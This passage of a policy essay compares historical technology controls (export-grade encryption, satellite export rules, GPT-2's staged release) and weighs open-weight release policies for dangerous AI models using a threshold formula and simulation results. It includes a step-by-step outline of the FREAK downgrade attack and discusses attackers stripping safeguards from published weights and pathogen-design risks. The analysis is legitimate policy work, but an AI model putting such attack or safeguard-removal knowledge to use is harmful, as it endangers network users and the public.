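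Strong encryption was never scarce, because academics had published the mathematics and foreign programmers could implement it. Phil Zimmermann's PGP, a free program for encrypting email, spread over the internet from 1991. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government limited only the supply of popular American software with strong encryption already built in.

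The controls therefore did little to stop a competent spy or a careful criminal, but they did affect the many people who used whatever encryption came with their browser. American intelligence agencies presumably gained some years of easily readable traffic. Its value may have been considerable, but outsiders can't judge because the agencies don't publish what they learned. Foreign software companies gained customers. Without the controls, ordinary users abroad would probably have had strong encryption several years earlier.

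Online commerce made the policy hard to sustain. The government moved regulation to the Commerce Department in 1996 and loosened the rules for mass-market and open-source software in 2000, according to the timeline in *The Legacy of Export-Grade Cryptography in the 21st Century*. But programmers had written the weak "export-grade" option into the protocols that secure web traffic, and many websites continued to support it. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that exploited this:

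1. An attacker on the network between a browser and a website alters the browser's opening message so that it requests export-grade encryption.
2. A website that still supports the option replies with a 512-bit RSA key.
3. The browser never asked for a weak key and should refuse it. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) explains that a bug in widely used software, including Apple's, made some browsers accept it.
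4. The attacker works out the two prime numbers behind the key and can then read or change the traffic.

The last step had once needed a very large computation, but by 2015 it took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing (CITP, *FREAK Attack*, 2015). About 12% of popular websites appeared to be vulnerable, and so was the public site of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence agency.

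Logjam, which researchers announced that May, did much the same to Diffie-Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key. It exploited a weakness in the protocol itself, so it worked even on browsers without the FREAK bug. Many servers shared the same 512-bit prime, and after about a week of calculation on that prime, an attacker could break an individual connection in about a minute. Roughly 8% of popular sites were vulnerable. Threatpost counts three attacks on export-grade encryption within a year.

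The damage is hard to measure. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) judged FREAK better suited to state agencies than to ordinary criminals, because the attacker must be able to intercept the connection. Some of the blame belongs to the programmers who left the weak option switched on for 15 years after they could have removed it. Still, Adrian (2016) is right in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that the export rules ended up harming people who used modern encryption. Those people included Americans, although the rules were meant to weaken foreigners' security.

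AI developers now publish deliberately weakened models, such as those trained without attack code. A weakened model doesn't make a strong one less secure in the way an export key did. But if leaving out attack code makes a model write less secure programs, people could still be running those programs long after the restriction ends. Nobody has shown that this happens, and developers could test for it before release.

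### Communications satellites: a control that customers tried to avoid

In the 1990s American companies often launched satellites on Chinese rockets because they were cheap. After two launches failed, engineers from the American manufacturers Hughes and Loral helped work out why. A congressional committee concluded that this help could also improve Chinese missiles. Congress put commercial communications satellites and their parts on the munitions list from March 1999, so a company needed State Department approval even to sell them to a close ally.

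American satellites were scarce only in that few companies in the world could build good ones, and several of the other companies were European. The controls stopped China from launching satellites that openly contained American parts, but China still improved its rockets and built its own satellites, and by 2008 it was launching them for Nigeria and Venezuela.

People still dispute how much the controls cost American firms. According to industry figures, the American share of worldwide satellite manufacturing revenue fell from somewhat over 60% in the late 1990s to around 40% in the following decade. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade body that was lobbying for looser rules, estimated that the controls had cost manufacturers $21 billion in sales between 1999 and 2009. But investment in telecommunications also collapsed after 2000, and European manufacturers merged and improved.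 Customers order so few large satellites each year that a handful of contracts can shift the shares noticeably. The fall in market share is consistent with harm from the controls, but the figures don't establish how much of it they caused.

The behaviour of foreign suppliers is better evidence. Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian manufacturer, began advertising satellites free of parts that fell under the American rules, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. The main reason to buy such a satellite was to avoid dealing with the US government, so the controls clearly created some demand for substitutes. But even a company trying to do without American parts found it difficult. The satellites contained some controlled components because an American supplier, Aeroflex, had classified them wrongly. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million settlement in 2013.

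In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most communications satellites could come off the munitions list without endangering security. The rules changed in 2014, though exports to China remained banned. Without the controls, American firms would probably have kept more of the market, and China might have learned something from further launches. Nobody outside the government can say how much that would have helped China's missiles.

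The customers' reaction is the part of the satellite case most relevant to hosted AI models. Foreign buyers had a nearly equivalent product available and didn't want another country's officials to decide whether they could use what they had paid for. People who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 had the same complaint, and they can switch much faster, because a company can download an open-weight model in an afternoon, while a satellite takes years to order and build.

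### GPT-2: nine months of staged release

Commey calls the gradual release of GPT-2 the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters, in February 2019. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Between releases, it looked for misuse and gave outside researchers early access.

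OpenAI had described its method in a paper, and the training text came from public web pages. Other people mainly lacked computing power and experience, which did not delay them for long. In August two recent graduates of Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The restriction on the full-size model had therefore held for about six months. A student in Munich, Connor Leahy, had announced his own copy in June but decided not to publish it after talking to OpenAI and others. His copy also turned out to be weaker than the original, and his decision made little difference once the Brown graduates published theirs.

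In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but its partners' research was more worrying. In a Cornell study, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too low to rely on by itself.

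Finding no misuse could mean that GPT-2 was fairly harmless, that the delay worked, or that OpenAI couldn't detect the misuse. The first explanation seems the most likely, because the full weights have been public since November 2019 and no flood of fake news from GPT-2 followed. The model's text often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, and propagandists could hire people who wrote more coherently. Immediate release would therefore probably have done little harm. OpenAI's worry about where the technology was heading was reasonable, but it was premature for this model.

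The delay in releasing GPT-2 made other researchers wait a few months and brought OpenAI a good deal of publicity. It didn't give the company lasting power, because the delay was temporary. The following year, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and kept the weights private, with no date for publishing them.

### Which features carry over to AI models

How well each case predicts the effect of restricting AI depends on a few features of the technology.

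| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | Satellites | GPT-2 | Leading AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None | Specialised parts and factories | About $50,000 of computing | Large numbers of advanced chips for training, far fewer for running |
| Copying | Hard | Almost free | Hard | Almost free | Almost free once someone has the weights |
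| Falling cost | Centrifuges came within reach of most states over decades | Breaking weak keys became very cheap | Slow | Fast | Fast for a fixed capability |
| Civilian demand | Mostly for power stations | Very high | High | Low in 2019 | Very high |

A leading model resembles a nuclear programme while it is being trained, because a government can control the chips. Once the weights are public, the model is more like encryption software, because people can copy it for free. The history of nuclear controls can therefore support controls on training, but it includes no example of anyone recalling a weapon that could be copied this way.

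Businesses needed encryption, and their demand weakened the export controls on it. Of the two AI capabilities that worry people most, finding software flaws has similarly broad demand, because every company that writes code has a use for it. Few people need help with the other, altering a pathogen, so a restriction on it would face much less commercial pressure and might last longer, even though the model weights are just as easy to copy.

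In three of the cases, the restriction continued after the people it was meant to stop had a substitute. PGP was circulating nine years before the government loosened the encryption rules, and China was launching its own satellites for foreign customers seven years before the satellite rules changed. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 about eleven weeks after the Brown graduates released their version. It had been planning to publish anyway, and each stage of the release gave it a chance to review the evidence. The encryption and satellite rules had no schedule for review, so they continued until their opponents had enough support to change them.

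## Weigh the estimates and choose a release policy

American officials kept the encryption and satellite controls for years after foreigners had substitutes, partly because they had no deadline for comparing the controls' remaining benefits with their harms. Making that comparison for an AI model takes more than adding up the six estimates, because some determine whether others matter. If attackers can already download an equivalent model, restricting this one gives defenders no extra time, however well they would have used it. If defenders can't use extra time, a long lag is worth much less. The harm from the power that a restriction creates also depends on how long the restriction lasts.

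### Four policies compared

Commey combines most of these estimates in a single calculation. He compares four things a developer could do with a model it has already trained:

1. Controlled access: the developer hosts the model and decides who may use it.
2. Defenders first, then release: selected defenders get the model immediately, and the public gets the weights, with safeguards, on a set date.
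3. Open weights with safeguards: the developer publishes the weights immediately, with trained refusals and other default protections.
4. Open weights with few safeguards: the developer publishes the weights immediately and leaves most of those protections out.

For each policy, Commey adds up the benefits over time, then subtracts the harm attackers do and a one-time amount for irreversible losses. The benefits include privacy, competition and local control as well as security. Controlled access can also cause irreversible losses, for instance if a government captures the provider or one failure cuts off every customer. His baseline sets those losses to zero, so a reviewer who fears entrenchment has to supply a figure for them.

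The calculation assumes that sophisticated attackers remove any safeguards from published weights. In the baseline, the safeguards still prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse, but they make defenders' work with the model 13% less effective. Safeguards that sophisticated attackers can remove are therefore often worth having, but not if there is little opportunistic misuse to prevent.

Controlled access does rather badly in this model because the developer admits very few defenders, so most get almost no protection from it until they find a substitute elsewhere. A developer that let any hospital use the AI system on the developer's servers would probably get better results than the figures below.

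### When faster attackers favour release

Suppose sophisticated attackers would do 100 units of harm, after discounting, if they had the model from the start, and the other effects of publishing the weights add up to a net gain of 40 units over controlled access. This gain counts the extra protection and other benefits, minus opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses. If sophisticated attackers had no other way to get the capability, publication would be 60 units worse than controlled access.

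If attackers could find a substitute, they would do some of that harm even if access were controlled, so publication would be responsible for less of it. If they could find one immediately, substitution would offset all 100, the maximum. Commey's θ (theta) is publication's disadvantage when attackers have no substitute, divided by that maximum. Here it is 60/100, or 0.6.

As the model's access results showed, attackers who find substitutes at rate λ keep a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the access that immediate release would have given them, where ρ is the discount rate. The two policies are equally good when that share equals θ. Solving for λ gives the threshold:

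$$\lambda^* = \frac{\rho\,\theta}{1-\theta}$$

With ρ = 0.35 and θ = 0.6, the threshold is 0.35 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.525 a year, which corresponds to an average wait of about 1.9 years. Publication is the better policy if sophisticated attackers would find a substitute sooner than that on average, and controlled access is better if they would take longer.

| Net gain from publication, leaving out sophisticated attackers (whose full harm is 100) | θ | Threshold per year | Publication is better if attackers' average wait is under |
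|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.4 | 0.23 | 4.3 years |
| 40 | 0.6 | 0.525 | 1.9 years |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 8.6 months |
| 10 | 0.9 | 3.15 | 3.8 months |

Sometimes no threshold exists. If the net gain is zero or negative, because opportunists would do great damage or the irreversible losses are very large, control is better however quickly sophisticated attackers find substitutes. If the net gain is 100 or more, publication is better even if those attackers would never have got the capability otherwise. In both cases, how fast rival states are catching up doesn't affect the choice.

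Commey also works out what happens when each additional defender contributes more protection. Volunteers who maintain different programs, in different languages, can find problems that one central team would miss. If this raised the net gain from 40 to 50, the threshold would fall to 0.35 a year, and publication would be better whenever attackers' average wait was under about 2.9 years. The result holds only if publication gives the capability to more defenders than control would, after allowing for the friction that safeguards cause. People who download the model but never use it to protect anything don't count as defenders.

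The discount rate also has a large effect. A rate of 0.35 a year makes a benefit one year away worth about 70% of the same benefit today, so a delay in attacks is valuable in itself. With a rate of 0.10 and the same θ, the threshold drops to 0.15 a year, or an average wait of 6.7 years. A reviewer who cares nearly as much about distant years as about this one should therefore place less value on a restriction that only postpones harm.

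### What the simulation adds

The threshold comes from comparing only two policies and assuming that harm rises in proportion to what attackers can do. In the full model, Commey compares all four policies, lets harm rise faster as attackers get further ahead of defenders, and chooses the best length for the defenders' head start, up to two years. He then repeats the comparison for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, spread evenly over ranges he selected.

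| Policy | Score with baseline assumptions (higher is better) | Share of the 2,048 combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Defenders first, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with few safeguards | −1.955 | 6.8% |

In the baseline, a head start of 1.72 years narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation, since it is close to the two-year limit he imposed.

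Each policy is best under some conditions. With the other inputs at their baseline values, open weights with few safeguards are best when opportunistic misuse is very low, because safeguards then have little to prevent. Open weights with safeguards are best when misuse is moderate, and a head start for defenders is best when it is higher. Controlled access is best when misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes.

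The percentages are shares of the combinations of assumptions, not probabilities. Controlled access was best in about 375 of the 2,048 combinations, but that would mean an 18.3% chance only if every combination were equally likely, and nobody has evidence that they are. The ranges of the assumptions are also a matter of judgement. When Commey narrowed them and changed nothing else, controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations. When he widened them, its share rose to 32.3%, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

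In this model, the case for controlled access depends more on how many opportunistic attackers a release would enable and how much everyone else would gain than on what China or other states will have next year, which is the focus of much of the public argument. Controlled access's share rises from 2.5% to 38.2% between the lowest and highest quarters of the range for opportunistic misuse, and falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the benefits of openness grow. Between the slowest and fastest quarters for sophisticated attackers, it falls only from 25.3% to 12.9%.

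Commey lists six inputs that nobody has measured. For most of them, some related evidence exists, though not enough to supply a number.

| Unmeasured input | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|
| Time sophisticated attackers need to find an adequate substitute | The lag between closed and open-weight models, which measures release dates and not what attackers do |
| Time and cost for different defenders to obtain a substitute they can legally use | Hugging Face's quick switch to GLM 5.2, by a company that works with such models every day |
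| Time from getting a model to having protection in place | Anthropic's count of patched flaws, which stops before users install the patches |
| Number of attackers whom only an easy public release would enable, and the harm they would do | A few cases of apparently lone attackers using free hacking software |
| Extra protection from wider participation, and whether capability converts more cheaply into attack or defence | Tests of attacks on undefended networks, with no matching tests of defence |
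| How often a provider's safeguards block legitimate work, and how long it takes to get an exception | One break-in, with no controlled comparison |

The fourth input deserves the most research because the simulation is so sensitive to it. It is also among the hardest to study, because it concerns people who haven't attacked anyone yet.

### A model that finds software vulnerabilities

Suppose that late in 2026 a developer has a hosted model that finds and exploits software flaws better than any open-weight model. Epoch AI's October figures suggest that open-weight models will match it in six to seven months, and one probably will, because several developers are publishing strong models. Leaving attack material out of the training data would not solve the problem, because a model can find flaws with ordinary programming skill.

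If the net gain from publication is 40, as in the example above, an average wait of about half a year is far below the threshold of 1.9 years, so keeping the model closed permanently is the wrong choice. Immediate publication is also unattractive, because lone attackers would get the model on the same day as hospitals that haven't patched anything. It seems best to give defenders supervised access now and plan to publish the weights, with safeguards, after about six months, provided the defenders have protected the most widely used systems by then.

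Commey's model gives this order some support. When he added a delay between publication and effective use, immediate release beat a head start only if defenders got the published AI model working sooner than sophisticated attackers did, and a spy agency will usually get it working before a rural hospital does.

The estimate most likely to reverse this choice, in either direction, is how long attackers would have to wait. If another developer has already published an equivalent model, there is no head start. When an attacker already has a substitute, Commey's rule is that publication is worthwhile if the yearly gain to defenders and other users, minus any added misuse, exceeds the discount rate times the one-time loss. At his rate, publication that causes an irreversible loss of 100 units is worthwhile only if the net gain is more than 35 units a year. But if the other open-weight developers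 stopped publishing and attackers had to wait three years on average, controlled access would be the better policy.

The figure of 40 is also a guess, and slow patching would reduce it. If it fell to 10, publication would be worthwhile only if attackers' average wait was under 3.8 months, so a six-month wait would be too long. A developer should check the attackers' wait first, because one announcement can change it overnight, but the developer also needs a realistic figure for patching before setting a release date.

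### A model that designs biological molecules

The second decision concerns a specialised model that learns from genetic or protein sequences and proposes new ones. Scientists use such models in work on drugs and vaccines. One example, Evo (2024), works with DNA, RNA and proteins. Some of these models have only a few hundred million parameters, according to the *Recommendations* chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). A rule that applied only to very large models would miss them.

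Suppose a new design model can propose changes that make a virus spread more easily. A vaccine would take many months at best, and a single successful attack could kill millions. Filtering viral sequences out of the training data offers little protection, because attackers could cheaply retrain the model on them, as Maiwald and colleagues did with another model.

Experts have disagreed about how urgent the danger is. *Beyond the Binary* compares two American reports, one by the National Academies of Sciences and one by the research organisation RAND. The National Academies concluded that design tools couldn't produce a pandemic-level pathogen by themselves. RAND looked mainly at general language models and warned that they were rapidly approaching expert level in biology. Both found that an attacker would still need considerable scientific skill. That is reassuring about novices but less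 informative about a trained biologist who uses both design tools and language models.

On these assumptions the developer should choose controlled access, with no release date. It could keep the model on its own servers and let vetted scientists use it there, in what *Beyond the Binary* calls a sandbox. The same proposal would let credentialed researchers download some restricted models, following the example of medical databases such as the UK Biobank. However, each download is another copy that someone could steal. Supervised access should also be cheap and quick to obtain. Gomes argues that a monitored service with subsidised access would keep more users where someone can audit them.

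Publication would have a negative net gain against the threshold, because the harm from newly enabled attackers would outweigh everything else. This would be true however soon a state laboratory could build its own design model. A lower estimate of how much the model raises the chance of a successful attack could reverse the choice.

In a hypothetical case, an attack would kill 10 million people, and publishing the weights, instead of hosting the model for scientists, would speed up medicine enough to save 1,000 lives a year. Publication would be worthwhile if it raised the yearly chance of an attack by one in 100,000, which would mean 100 expected deaths a year, but not if it raised the chance by one in 1,000, which would mean 10,000. The break-even point is an increase of one in 10,000, and nobody can currently say whether a given model is above or below it. A laboratory trial with trained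 biologists would help. So would evidence that DNA suppliers reliably refuse dangerous orders, because a design is of little use to someone who can't get it made.

### Published rules for deciding

The US government considered these questions two years before the disputes of 2026, in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024). Its chapter on options, *Policy Approaches*, compares restricting weights, monitoring them, and accepting or promoting openness. It gives models trained on biological data as an example where restriction might help. Its arguments against restriction are that risks would persist if other countries kept publishing weights, and that some commenters thought the First Amendment protects publishing them.

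NTIA recommended monitoring because it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. For each risk, officials would select warning signs, set a threshold for each, and prepare possible responses. They would restrict access to model weights only if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. NTIA also admitted that the government couldn't yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively.

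NTIA says that restrictions work best before a capability appears in open weights, and it calls the lag before that happens the "policymaking runway". With a lag of four to seven months, a government that starts drafting rules when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability will probably finish too late, so it needs to have its thresholds ready beforehand.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order from which NTIA took its definition of a dual-use model. Commey reports that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open-weight models and called for stricter enforcement of chip controls. Government testers kept measuring models, but in 2026 Tse and colleagues still found no agreed thresholds for open weights. When the government did act, in June 2026, it acted against Anthropic's hosted models through a private letter. A presidential memorandum that month directed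 agencies to ensure that no vendor could disable their essential AI systems. Monitoring was sensible advice in 2024, but without agreed thresholds it only postpones a decision.

Tse and colleagues propose three zones. In the green zone, where even a maliciously altered version would pose an acceptable risk, the developer publishes the weights. In the yellow zone it releases the model in stages or to approved users, and in the red zone it suspends release. The amount of testing depends on how the model compares with the best closed models, and any model that surpasses them gets the most intensive testing and an outside audit. To choose a zone, a reviewer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do once altered, and how well society could cope. Tse and colleagues want the reviewer to make one overall judgement rather than apply a separate test for each factor,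 so two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones.

The framework's example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, from Z.AI, which helped write the framework. In August 2026, the company cited dual-use risks and let vetted security partners evaluate the model first. It then widened access and, after completing its safety evaluations, published the weights by mid-October. The staging gave some defenders early access to the model, but two months was very little time to install patches.

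*A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published by the American developer Thinking Machines in July 2026, proposes a simpler rule, that a developer repeatedly choose the most open option the evidence supports. Access might begin with a small group on the developer's servers, widen to the public, with monitoring, and then to hosted fine-tuning, and end with published weights, though the last step is never automatic. For its own Inkling models, the company ran internal tests, brought in four outside organisations, and fine-tuned versions to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it hasn't yet defined what evidence should move a model to the next stage or stop it, so outsiders can't yet check whether the company has followed its own rule.

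*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* is the strictest of the 2026 proposals and puts regulators in charge of its three tiers. Tier 1 is for learning, Tier 2 for research and development, and Tier 3 for the most capable systems, whose weights nobody may publish. A regulator scores each system on capability, on how independently it acts, on the consequences in its field, and on its purpose and safety record. The system's highest score determines its tier. A small biological design model with modest general ability could therefore go into a high tier, whereas a limit based on model size would miss it.

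| Rule | Who decides | When weights may be public | Whether existing substitutes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA | Government | Unless the added risks substantially outweigh the added benefits | Yes |
| Tse and colleagues | Mainly the developer | When the risk is acceptable even after malicious changes | Yes |
| Thinking Machines | The developer | When evidence about the model and about society's defences supports it | Yes |
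| MAIAM | A regulator or independent body | In Tier 1 and parts of Tier 2, never in Tier 3 | No |

The last column matters most for the vulnerability-finding model. Under MAIAM, a developer would have to keep that model closed even after a rival had published an equivalent. This would hold back defenders but hardly any attackers. For the biological model, a strict default seems right until someone measures the danger.

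Another weakness of the two frameworks that leave the decision to the developer is that the developer may have a financial interest in it. Commey points out that controlled access protects a developer's subscription income whether or not it delays any attacker. Publishing can also make the developer money, while other people are harmed by misuse. Both frameworks therefore need an outside check on the evidence, whether the developer would gain from restricting access or from publishing.

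### Events that should reopen a decision

A decision should state in advance what would change it. Commey wants each release memorandum to state the period it covers, the groups affected, each group's chance of having the capability with and without release, and the evidence behind the estimates of harm and protection. He also lists events that should trigger a review without waiting for the next generation of models. The table adds several more.

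| Event | What to estimate again | What it usually favours |
|---|---|---|
| A rival publishes comparable weights, or someone leaks them | Attackers' wait | Release |
| New software makes older open-weight models much more capable | Attackers' wait | Release |
| The leading open-weight developers stop publishing | Attackers' wait | Restriction |
| Running a model of this size becomes much cheaper | Number of opportunists who could use it | Restriction, if no equivalent is public |
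| Testers cheaply remove safeguards or restore filtered knowledge | Misuse that a release would enable | Restriction |
| Defenders finish the repairs they planned | Harm that attackers could still do | Release |
| A trial finds that a model greatly helps trained biologists | Chance of a successful attack | Restriction |
| A government or provider cuts off users arbitrarily | Cost of depending on whoever controls access | Release, or independent control of access |

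A change to the model itself should also reopen the decision. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the relevant tests after any material change in training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release. For example, a model that was harmless as a chatbot may become harmful once it can run programs by itself.

Some reviews should happen on a fixed date even if none of these events has been noticed, because several of them are easy to miss. An attacker who steals weights won't announce it, and a slow fall in running costs attracts little attention.

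These reviews can loosen a restriction at any time, but they can't restore one after the model is published. If a published model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, Tse and colleagues say others have to respond. Hosting sites can remove copies, cloud companies can check who is renting enough chips to run it, software makers can release patches faster, and DNA suppliers can tighten their screening.
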